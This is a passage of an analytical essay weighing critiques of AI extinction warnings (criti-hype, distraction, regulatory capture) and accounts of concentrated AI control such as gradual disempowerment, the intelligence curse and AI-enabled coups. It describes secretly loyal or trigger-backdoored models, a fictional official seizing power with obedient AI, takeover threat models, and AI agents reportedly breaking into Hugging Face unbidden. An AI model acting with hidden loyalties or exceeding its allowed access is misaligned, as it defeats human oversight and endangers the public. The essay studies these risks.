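| Warnings advertise the product | Investors or customers pay more because of them |
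| They distract from present harms | Voters, legislators or funders do less about those harms than they otherwise would |
| They win rules that favour large firms | Firms that give warnings get laws that cost their rivals more than themselves |
| They reserve expertise for insiders | Journalists and officials rely on insiders for questions that other people understand better |

These charges can all be true even if no one is lying. Richard Seymour, who makes the first two in Jacobin, does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. He is describing what their warnings do for the industry, whatever they intend. The economist Bruce Yandle called a similar arrangement "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists in the American South supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, gained because the laws closed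 their competitors for a day. The Baptists' sincerity made the laws easier to pass.

### Danger as a selling point

Seymour calls the warnings "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word in 2021 for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". He was mainly criticizing academics and journalists who believed companies' boasts and turned them into warnings.

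Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* describes how many people blamed Brexit and Donald Trump's 2016 victory on Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used Facebook data to target voters. The journalist Joseph Bernstein pointed out that this alarm helped Facebook's sales pitch, since Facebook earns its money by telling advertisers it can influence people. Similarly, warnings that AI could kill everyone imply that it is extremely capable, which might make investors want a share of it.

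Seymour adds a second way for warnings to raise money: "The risk is the justification". If careful companies stop, he argues, careless ones will build the dangerous system, so the careful ones need enough money to stay ahead. Anthropic has told investors something similar, presenting its share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

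Anthropic needs investors. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, but that it lost $8 billion on its operations and plans to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips in the coming years. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion. Anthropic has also agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX by 2029. Together, these two commitments are about 14 times its revenue for the first half of 2026.

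Anthropic's strong motive to impress investors does not show that talk of extinction impresses them. The company filed its prospectus, the document that describes a business to possible shareholders, in October 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages cover risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have to disclose such risks, and shareholders can sue a company that hides them, so the list is weak evidence that Anthropic uses talk of extinction to attract investors. The founders' letter to shareholders, which presents Anthropic as the company that takes these dangers seriously, is closer to advertising.

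Anthropic planned a share sale that could raise as much as $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The company evidently did not expect its warnings to drive investors away, but its revenue growth is a simpler explanation for that confidence than the idea that danger appeals to investors.

Warnings can also cost a company money. AI stocks fell in September while executives were talking about extinction, as Lennard acknowledges, although share prices fall for many reasons. Anthropic told investors that a serious accident at any leading AI company could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business. OpenAI had filed confidentially for its own share sale in June, but the Los Angeles Times reports that, as safety risks mounted, Altman signalled it would not go ahead.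 The pauses of 2026 were also expensive.

Noah Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, compares the AI companies to a door-to-door salesman whose microwave cooks food perfectly but also paralyses the customer's family and might wipe out humanity. His comparison works better for customers than for investors, who might buy shares in a dangerous product if they expected other people to use it. But a company can make its AI look powerful without frightening anyone. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Seymour considers that hype as well, because other mathematicians had done important earlier work and nobody had formally reviewed the result, as Internazionale reports.

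Evidence that warnings increase investment in the industry as a whole is also hard to find. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of existential risk was spreading. They attribute both to ChatGPT, whose success attracted investors, while the rush to build better systems made people worry more. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but their explanation is still plausible. Testing it would require comparing how much similar companies raised with and without such warnings.

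Seymour's argument, like Cohen's functional explanation of capitalism, needs a mechanism. If the warnings persist because they help companies, something has to connect the benefit to the warnings. Investors could do this by giving more money to founders who talk about danger, whose companies would then grow and hire people who share their fears. This is most plausible for Anthropic, which set out to be the careful AI company. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei's claim that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. If he is right, Anthropic gains when customers worry about unsafe AI, provided they also believe that its own models are safer.

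### Distraction from present harms

Lennard finds the timing of the September warnings suspicious, because they came as opposition to data centres was growing and schools were banning AI from classrooms. O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that fear of a future machine makes people overlook the people AI already harms. He mentions content moderators, many of them in poor countries, whose work is much like that of ChatGPT's labellers in Kenya.

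Exaggerating what AI can do may also cause harm directly. Seymour argues that employers can use the threat of automation to hold down wages before machines can do the work. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that inflated claims have encouraged people to use unreliable AI in war and health care, and to trust its answers when they are wrong. Claims that AI will cure diseases could mislead people just as easily, so this objection applies to hype in general.

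In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about either existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read nothing. They then rated AI's capacity to cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened.

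The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines raised or lowered average ratings compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some differences will look convincing by chance, so they adjusted the results for this. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after the adjustment.

| What participants rated | Scale | First test | June 2024 |
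|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* (February) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

The headlines made people slightly more worried about existential risk. If they had also distracted people from present harms, the other three rows should show clear falls. The only fall, in the perceived impact of immediate harm in May, narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment and disappeared in the larger June experiment. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

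This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about lost jobs or misinformation. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, and the experiments took place two years before Coxon resigned. Participants rated the impact of existential and immediate harms about equally, which suggests that some of them did not take extinction literally.

The experiments measured public concern, not what legislators discuss or what funders pay for. People can worry about two dangers at once, but if a parliamentary committee has 20 days for hearings, each day spent on superintelligence leaves one fewer for other dangers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction among individuals but leaves open the effects of doom talk on regulators, funding and political agendas.

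O'Sullivan thinks doom talk has distracted governments. His examples are President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, and the European Union's AI Act. The order placed its strongest obligations on developers of very large models, and the British taskforce focused on extreme risks. But as he acknowledges, the order also covered civil rights, labour and discrimination. Trump revoked it in January 2025, so talk of extinction did not secure its rules for long. The AI Act is an even weaker example, because most of its detailed obligations concern uses such as hiring, policing and credit, and only one part deals with general-purpose models.

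American legislators have also continued to act on present harms. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. That year 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures, many of them about how people already use AI. These laws count against the claim that doom talk has crowded out all other concerns, but legislators might have done more without it. A better test would be to compare the agendas of several parliaments before and after the warnings spread in 2023.

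O'Sullivan's claim about research is better supported. Donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good possible with limited resources, have put significant money into AI safety, and young researchers tend to follow money and prestige. How much other research loses depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. If a donor would have spent it on malaria nets, research on biased algorithms has lost no funding, though it may still lose talented people. That research does lose directly when a university moves a post from it to AI safety.

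Vinsel made a related complaint in a 2024 essay, which the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* discusses. He wrote that academics who condemn the harms of technology often study the latest fashionable invention, which few people use yet, and neglect the things that are hurting people now. If he is right, hype of every kind diverts attention from present harms, and critics contribute to this.

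### Rules that favour large firms

Regulatory capture means an industry gets the state to regulate it in ways that serve the industry. Rules can protect large companies because part of the cost of obeying them is fixed. If a safety licence cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on the licence, while a start-up with $10 million would spend all of it.

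The best evidence for this charge comes from 2023. In May, Altman warned the US Senate about the dangers of AI and proposed a government agency to license the most capable systems. OpenAI could have afforded a licence more easily than most of its future rivals, although Altman also said the rules should not burden small companies. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes another way companies might benefit, by appearing to welcome regulation of dangerous future systems while avoiding it for the products they sell now. In June, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied the EU not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk under the AI Act.

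In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) says he thinks talk of extinction helped weaken the AI Act. He contrasts AI executives with tobacco executives, who met in New York in 1953 and decided to respond to evidence against cigarettes by asking for more research. AI executives, he argues, draw attention to future dangers instead of disputing present ones. He notes that in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a public statement about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and then praised the industry's voluntary rules in the United States.

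Her speech shows that the companies' language reached a powerful politician, but the later history of the AI Act does not fit his account well. That December, negotiators added obligations for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful. When the Commission proposed delaying some of the Act's rules in November 2025, it argued that companies needed simpler regulation to compete. European business groups had made the same argument for years without mentioning extinction.

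In the United States, the leading AI companies have often disagreed about regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety plans for the most expensive models and made developers liable for some disasters. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. OpenAI wanted California to treat companies as complying with its rules if they followed comparable federal or European arrangements.

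AI companies have also disagreed over federal policy. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. Amodei argued against the ban, while OpenAI had asked the White House that spring to protect AI companies from a patchwork of state rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a larger bill.

SB 53's main obligations apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is a poor example of large firms using rules to drive out small ones. Anthropic may still have gained from it, since it already published safety procedures and its larger rivals had to do the same. But a law can benefit both a company and the public, as the potters' proposed law on children's working hours would have done.

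Lobbying spending gives little support to the idea that the companies issuing warnings dominate politics. In federal disclosures for 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million. These totals cover all of a company's lobbying, and Meta has many interests besides AI, so they don't show how much it spent on AI rules.

Campaign spending is easier to interpret. Leading the Future, a political organisation that opposes strict state regulation of AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for advanced AI. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta put tens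 of millions of dollars into its own committees for state elections.

A large part of the industry is paying to spread the opposite of doom talk, the message that AI will bring prosperity and that strict rules will help China. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, has used Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists to accuse AI companies of exploiting sincere fears to keep out competitors. Swoboda and colleagues report that Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, argued that AI's current problems deserved more attention than speculation about its future. Critics on the left make both arguments too, but for different ends.

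Even the concept of criti-hype has been useful to the industry. Yann LeCun (2023), then Meta's chief AI scientist, praised Vinsel's essay for exposing people who magnify the imagined dangers of new technology. Anyone who distrusts warnings because they serve Anthropic has the same reason to distrust reassurance that serves Meta.

### Who counts as an expert

Philip Ball argues in his Prospect essay that the public has learned to defer to technologists because they present AI as the work of unusually clever men, beyond ordinary people's understanding. He thinks enthusiasts and doom writers have more in common than they admit, because both proclaim the technology's power. Schneier on Security (2023) similarly says that a technology elite with great power over the public conversation amplifies AI safety researchers' warnings.

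Ball is right that working in AI does not make someone an expert on extinction. An engineer at Anthropic may know better than anyone how a model behaves in training, but people's ability to correct a hostile system also depends on how laboratories guard viruses, how armies control weapons and how quickly governments respond. Biologists, soldiers and civil servants understand those things better than most programmers. Sociologists and historians may also be better judges of whether people would organise resistance.

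It is less clear that insiders have shut everyone else out. Swoboda and colleagues point out that many signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction came from outside the companies, including academics, politicians and members of civil society. That September, US senators invited union leaders and civil rights campaigners to a private meeting on AI, along with the heads of the largest technology companies. But an invitation does not guarantee influence, and executives can see politicians far more often than critics can.

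Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, examined 31 texts on AI, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release. They classified 13 as enthusiastic, 10 as catastrophist, 5 as critical and 3 as mixed. They found that public discussion of AI often attributes actions to machines, which hides the people behind those actions, and makes the future seem so settled that voters have little left to decide. However, they chose the texts to include prominent technology commentators with different views, so the proportions do not show how often the media consult critics. A count of the guests on news programmes would be better evidence of that.

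Companies also control much of the information that outside experts need, as METR and Redwood Research found when they investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. If outsiders can inspect a system only on the company's terms, insiders will know more about it because they have better access. That is a reason to give independent researchers more access, whatever one thinks about the risk of extinction.

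### Older warnings and suspect ones

AI companies did not invent the warnings about superintelligence to sell their products, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky were making them before modern chatbots were available to sell. In *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) recalls spending months, just over a decade ago, with people who feared extinction from AI, when it had little presence in everyday life. He did not believe them then, so he has no obvious reason to make their ideas look respectable now.

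But the warnings did help to create some of the companies. Seymour points out that OpenAI was founded in 2015 partly out of fear of AI, as a rival to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. People who took Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments seriously later joined a commercial race that neither man had intended to start. This is better evidence than the sales figures for Seymour's claim that a warning can have a function its author never wanted.

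Some people who warn of AI doom want the opposite of what the industry wants. Yudkowsky and Soares campaign for an international halt, and Coxon gave up his job. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* uses the companies' own predictions to ask why anyone should give private firms so much power over the future. If such arguments persuaded governments to stop the companies, the warnings would not have worked as advertising.

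Even if companies benefit from every warning they give, that is a reason to trust them less, but it does not make the danger less likely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a new system is dangerous, and its maker is 90% likely to issue a warning whether or not it is. The warning then carries no information, so the estimate should stay at 5%.

Now suppose that giving a warning would hurt the maker, so the maker would give one only 30% of the time if there were no danger. The warning is then three times as likely if the danger is real. The odds that the system is dangerous rise from 1:19 to 3:19, a probability of about 14%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a resignation is better evidence than an advertisement, and why neither can replace examining the system itself.

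When the possible loss is large, a warning is worth examining even if its source is suspect. *Big bang, low bar* defends this principle against a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. If a company that sold smoke alarms reported a fire in a block of flats, the residents should still look for smoke, even though they know the company profits from fires.

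## Concentrated control of AI as the danger

A company or a government needs thousands of people to carry out its plans, and those people can refuse. Several writers think AI could ruin humanity mainly by ending this dependence. Like the doom narratives, they warn of catastrophe, but they explain it by political economy, so the AI in their accounts may do exactly what its owners ask. Some expect a small group of owners or officials to rule everyone else, while Kulveit and colleagues think even the owners could eventually lose their power to the systems they run.

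### Gradual disempowerment in the economy, culture and the state

People influence society deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think that the influence people have simply by being needed matters more, and that people overlook it because they have always had it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Firms mostly make things people want because people have wages to spend. If AI could do nearly all work more cheaply, a firm that kept its staff would lose customers to one that didn't. Employers and students would also stop paying for training in skills they expected machines to take over, so machines would replace workers sooner.

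Wages might rise for a while, because the tasks machines still couldn't do would become more valuable, and then collapse once too few of those tasks remained. The healthy employment figures Kapoor and Narayanan cite are therefore compatible with this account but don't support it.

In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on dividends or state benefits but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI companies outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually hands control of the Earth to AI and dies out through pollution, exhausted resources or war. Critch's figure, like Hubinger's, is a personal judgement.

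In this account of culture, ideas compete for human attention. Until now every idea has needed people to spread it, so ideas that ruined their believers tended to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and have almost none today. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another could remove this dependence on people.

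Kulveit and colleagues see "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, as an early sign of a culture that no longer needs people. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. But Sydney did little harm, and it spread because people found it fascinating, so it is a poor example of such a culture.

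Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed rulers to be more responsive to their subjects. If AI companies paid most taxes and AI systems staffed the police and drafted the laws, governments would need people less. Citizens might still vote, but the politicians they elected might rely on an AI to tell them what the law was and how to change it.

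Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy part of society to repair a damaged one can create a new problem. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, people would depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on them for its money.

Being needed, however, helps people only if they can also organise, vote or leave. The eastern European lords in Brenner's account needed peasants more than ever after the Black Death, but forced them into serfdom. Stalin's government depended on Soviet workers and peasants and still let millions of them starve. The end of work would therefore matter less in a country where people had already lost those freedoms, and a country that kept those freedoms might cope better than Kulveit and colleagues expect.

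Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario, in which harms accumulate, doesn't require people to become unnecessary. In Jedlička's summary, the harms also include threats to digital and biological security and violations of rights. The scenario is easier to interrupt than gradual disempowerment, because reducing any one harm leaves society better able to withstand the final shock.

### The intelligence curse

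Luke Drago, who answered Mechanize's claim that full automation is inevitable, wrote *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) with Rudolf Laine. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people produce taxes and profits and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. A state builds schools because educated workers pay more tax. Silicon Valley companies have done their employees' laundry because those employees could easily find another job. Once AI does the work, such spending earns nothing. Parents may still want human teachers, but nobody with money has a financial reason to fund the school.

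Drago and Laine compare this future to rentier states, which live mainly on income from a natural resource. Many of these states suffer from the resource curse, meaning they grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Oil provides about 75% of government revenue in Saudi Arabia and about 30% in Norway. Corporate taxes provided an average of 11.5% in 2022 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Drago and Laine suggest treating a rise from that figure towards oil-state levels as a warning sign.

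However, their own examples show that the source of a government's money explains only part of how it treats people. The Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, close to the share Norway gets from oil. In 2024 an estimated 73.5% of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day, while Norway's oil fund was worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service long before it found oil, while Congo has suffered decades of dictatorship and war.

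Dictatorships with similar resources also differ. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and both had rulers who had taken power in the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to rulers' fear of revolt. The Sultan of Oman came to power during a long rebellion, so he had good reason to buy support with public services.

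Other writers leave out this variety when they repeat the comparison. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) lists Saudi Arabia and Oman among oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is false for both countries.

Scholars also dispute how far natural resources harm democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied records going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make countries less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments took over oil fields from foreign companies and started receiving most of the profits. If they are right, oil's political effects depended on who owned it, as critics of technological determinism would expect.

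Drago and Laine answer that AI would be worse than oil, because an oil state still needs people in its ministries and army and has to prepare for when the oil runs out. They also expect surveillance and cheap drones to remove the threat of revolt that helped the people of Oman. This may be true, but the history of oil can't show it, because no ruler has yet governed without human soldiers.

### What happens to strikes, votes and tax refusal

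An invented example shows how leverage could shrink even if no law changed. A government collects 100 a year, 70 of it from taxes on wages. AI then takes over most work. The government still collects 100, but only 10 comes from wages, and three AI companies pay 30 each. The starting share is not far from that of the United States. According to Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism*, income taxes provided 48% of federal revenue in 2023 and payroll taxes 36%, although some income tax falls on investments.

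| Effect on the government's revenue | When wages provide 70 | When wages provide 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One worker in five refuses to pay tax | −14 | −2 |
| Half of all workers strike for a year | −35 | −5 |
| Training raises everyone's wages by 10% | +7 | +1 |

Suppose the government can borrow enough to cover a loss of 10 a year. At first, workers could exhaust that borrowing if one in seven refused to pay tax. Later, all of them would have to refuse. Training that costs 5 a year pays for itself at first but later loses money, so a government that cares only about revenue will stop offering it.

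A strike loses more force than the table shows, because strikes once stopped trains and hospitals as well as tax payments. If AI runs the trains and hospitals, they keep operating during a strike. Meanwhile, one AI company that threatens to move abroad puts 30 in tax revenue at risk, as much as three in seven workers could have put at risk before by striking.

Each adult still has a vote, so a government that wants to win the next election has a reason to spend the companies' 90 on voters, as Norway's politicians also have. This protection is weak when a government ignores a result or cancels an election, because people have traditionally responded with strikes, tax refusal and protests that soldiers might refuse to break up. A constitution can survive the loss of these defences as long as nobody powerful tries to override it.

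In the arithmetic, every worker counts the same, but a few can matter much more than the rest. Iran in 1978 was a rentier state that had little need for most people's taxes. When its oil workers went on strike, production fell from about six million barrels a day to about one and a half million, and the Shah fled within months. Engineers who keep chip factories or power stations running might have similar leverage in an automated economy, until machines could replace them too.

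### Coups without soldiers

On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers were slow to act, citizens blocked their way, and within hours legislators got inside and voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which later removed Yoon from office, attributed the quick vote to the public's resistance and the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

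Most seizures of power need help from people who may object. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI could remove this obstacle. A president or company head could replace these people with AI systems that obey only one person. AI systems might also be secretly loyal, appearing to follow the law while serving whoever arranged their training. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, write propaganda and hack other people's weapons.

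Their story of a fictional Dr. Nathan Reeves combines these dangers. In 2030 he runs the US government's superintelligence project and gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer to him. He orders them to make every later system secretly loyal to him. Outside inspectors can't detect this because the project's AI is far ahead of theirs. The army then buys drones and tanks that contain the project's AI. When the president moves towards a war, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

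Researchers have already trained models that behave normally until a trigger appears, which makes secret loyalty plausible. But Reeves also needs his systems to stay loyal through several generations and in situations unlike any test. Unlike a takeover by disobedient AI, a coup requires AI that obeys the plotter. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody wanted them to, so a plotter in 2026 could not have relied on such agents.

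Readers of Davidson's summary debated whether a human coup might prevent an AI takeover. Suppose a coup would destroy 10% of the future's value and a takeover all of it. If a takeover has a 30% chance of happening, the expected loss is 30%, and a coup that was certain to prevent it would reduce that loss to 10%. The reply was that most people would oppose the plot, so the plotter would have to trust AI systems with the army while losing the help of people who could check them. This would give a misaligned system an excellent opportunity to take power, and it might keep its human ruler in place for as long as he was useful.

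Fear of a coup can also make one more likely. One reader suggested that leaders who feared their rivals' use of AI might put their own allies in charge of the laboratories. Davidson and colleagues think even powerful people should want safeguards, because nobody can be sure of winning.

### *Inhuman Power* and *Obsolete*

Marx held that only human labour creates new value, and many Marxists conclude that a fully automated capitalism would run out of profit. In *Inhuman Power*, however, Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff (2019) regard AI as a kind of machine that Marx could not have anticipated. They argue that a tool passes on its own cost to the product, but a machine with general abilities might take the worker's place in the economy, and capital could then keep growing without people. They expect capitalism to make humanity obsolete or turn people into technologically altered wage workers,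 unless a communist revolution prevents it.

Their scenario ends nearly as badly as Yudkowsky's, without requiring the AI to disobey anyone. Other Marxists may object that a machine cannot create value in Marx's sense, whatever it can do, but investors can replace their workers without settling this question.

The proposed solution, revolution, is more doubtful, because a revolution in one country would leave its government competing with the others. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The laboratory had no private owners seeking profit, but the Soviet Union still feared American weapons. A worldwide revolution might end such rivalry, but it would be at least as hard to achieve as the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

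The American journalist Garrison Lovely also wants to bring the left and the doom writers together, without requiring a revolution. His book *Obsolete* (2026) is for sceptics and left-wing readers as well as people who already work on AI, as he explains in *Help me launch Obsolete*. He replaces the term AGI with the "Obsoleting Machine". *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, an excerpt from the book, defines this as a machine that produces labour. The definition avoids arguments about whether a machine thinks like a person, since an employer cares only whether it does the job.

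Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* quotes Lovely's central charge that a tiny group with enormous resources is "attempting to render us obsolete". He treats this as a political problem that cuts across party lines. For example, Elon Musk has sided with a service workers' union against the Democrat Nancy Pelosi and the right-wing investor Marc Andreessen.

Lovely's critique of the industry also bears on extinction. He has argued that a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, so its owners would no more unplug it than they would the New York Stock Exchange. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra counts against this, but the company had other models to sell. Lovely's prediction is more plausible if switching off the machine would ruin its owner.

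### Jedlička's charge that nobody resists

Jedlička supports his charge of determinism by listing several processes that the gradual scenarios leave out. He thinks historians and sociologists already know these processes, which could slow the decline, reverse it or lead countries to different outcomes.

| Social mechanism | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Workers blame AI for layoffs, whether or not it caused them | People act before AI has done what they fear |
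| Mobilisation and countermobilisation | Luddites broke textile machines in 1811–12 | Displaced workers organise, and people who live off AI organise against them |
| Path dependence and lock-in | A British law of 1846 settled a fight over the width of railway tracks | An early rule or design limits later choices |
| Divergence between countries | The EU, China and the United States regulate AI differently | AI spreads at different speeds, so people do not lose influence everywhere at once |
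| Attachment and reactance | In one study, children bonded with a robot within days | Some people defend their AI companions, and others rebel against machines that limit their freedom |

Several of these could also speed up disempowerment. An early choice can lock in a bad system, and people who love an AI companion may vote against restricting it. Jedlička accepts this and doesn't claim to predict which way events will go. He also accepts that society might follow the gradual scenarios for years before a revolt.

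He exaggerates how passive people are in those scenarios. Kulveit and colleagues say people can still intervene, and suggest several ways to do so. But they also write that people who resist the pressure to use AI will eventually lose their place to those who don't, and they give no case in which resistance works.

Their best reply is that people need leverage to resist, and AI would take that leverage away. The theorems in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) imply that people have leverage over an AI only if they control something it needs and can't get elsewhere, so they lose leverage as the AI becomes more independent. However, the model assumes that a more capable AI is more independent and loses less from conflict. A very capable system that still needed human technicians to repair its chips would not fit these assumptions.

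People may also fail to notice the loss. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture forms the preferences by which people judge culture. If AI gradually changed what people valued, they would feel that they wanted something new and would see nothing to resist. That is possible, but some people already notice a loss. A software engineer told Jacobin's reviewer that he dreaded hearing colleagues ask why he didn't just give a problem to Claude. He gave it to Claude anyway and felt that he had become replaceable. His discomfort is consistent with the reactance Jedlička predicts, but he still used Claude, as Kulveit's account of competition would suggest.

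Resistance doesn't always need economic leverage, as English history shows. The Luddites were skilled workers, but the government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 had no vote and no union, and farmers could easily replace them. Yet the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged them the most effective machine-breakers of the century, because many farmers did without threshing machines for years afterwards. The labourers succeeded partly because they could burn a barn at night unseen, which would be much harder under the surveillance that Kulveit and colleagues expect.

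### Opposition to AI in 2026

Demonstrators marched against AI in San Francisco on 11 July 2026, four months before the protest that Coxon joined. This march, the AI employees' letter and the opposition to data centres support Jedlička's view that people would not watch in silence.

It is less clear that these opponents changed much. Marchers can attract attention, but AI companies don't need anything from them. Residents near a proposed data centre have more leverage, because the company needs land, electricity and permits. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects in about three months of 2025. But a company that one town turns away can try another, so residents have lasting leverage only if many towns refuse.

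AI companies' own staff have the most power over them. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he was back within days. Staff could in principle use the same power to slow research, but they may lose it if AI takes over more of that work.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed break-ins and security failures, not strikes or marches, so they give Jedlička little support. The events of that year do not confirm the reply to him either. Americans could still vote, and most still had their jobs, so if opponents achieved little, the reason was not that AI had already taken their leverage.

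Kulveit's claim that companies will use their wealth to protect themselves has better support, because Leading the Future raised far more to oppose strict state rules than Anthropic gave to the other side. Even so, the Senate rejected the proposed ban on state AI laws almost unanimously.

Comparing occupations would test the argument about leverage more directly. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI after a 148-day strike in 2023, when studios still needed their scripts. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, other workers whom AI can't yet replace should win similar limits, while translators, who have already lost much of their work, should find such limits much harder to win.

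### Would new owners remove the danger?

These accounts differ most clearly from takeover stories in what a change of ownership would achieve.

| Account | Who ends up in control | Would changing the owners remove the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | A misaligned AI | No, if the new owners train it in the same way |
| Gradual disempowerment | Perhaps no human at all | Not while the new owners have to compete |
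| Accumulating harms | Nobody, because society collapses | Partly, if the new owners gain less from surveillance and manipulation |
| Intelligence curse | The owners of AI and the governments they fund | Largely, if ordinary people own enough of it and can keep it |
| AI-enabled coup | A small group | Only if control is spread widely |
| *Inhuman Power* | Capital | Only if production for profit ends |

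Lovely's account belongs in two rows because new owners could decide not to replace workers, but they would still have to make a dangerous machine safe.

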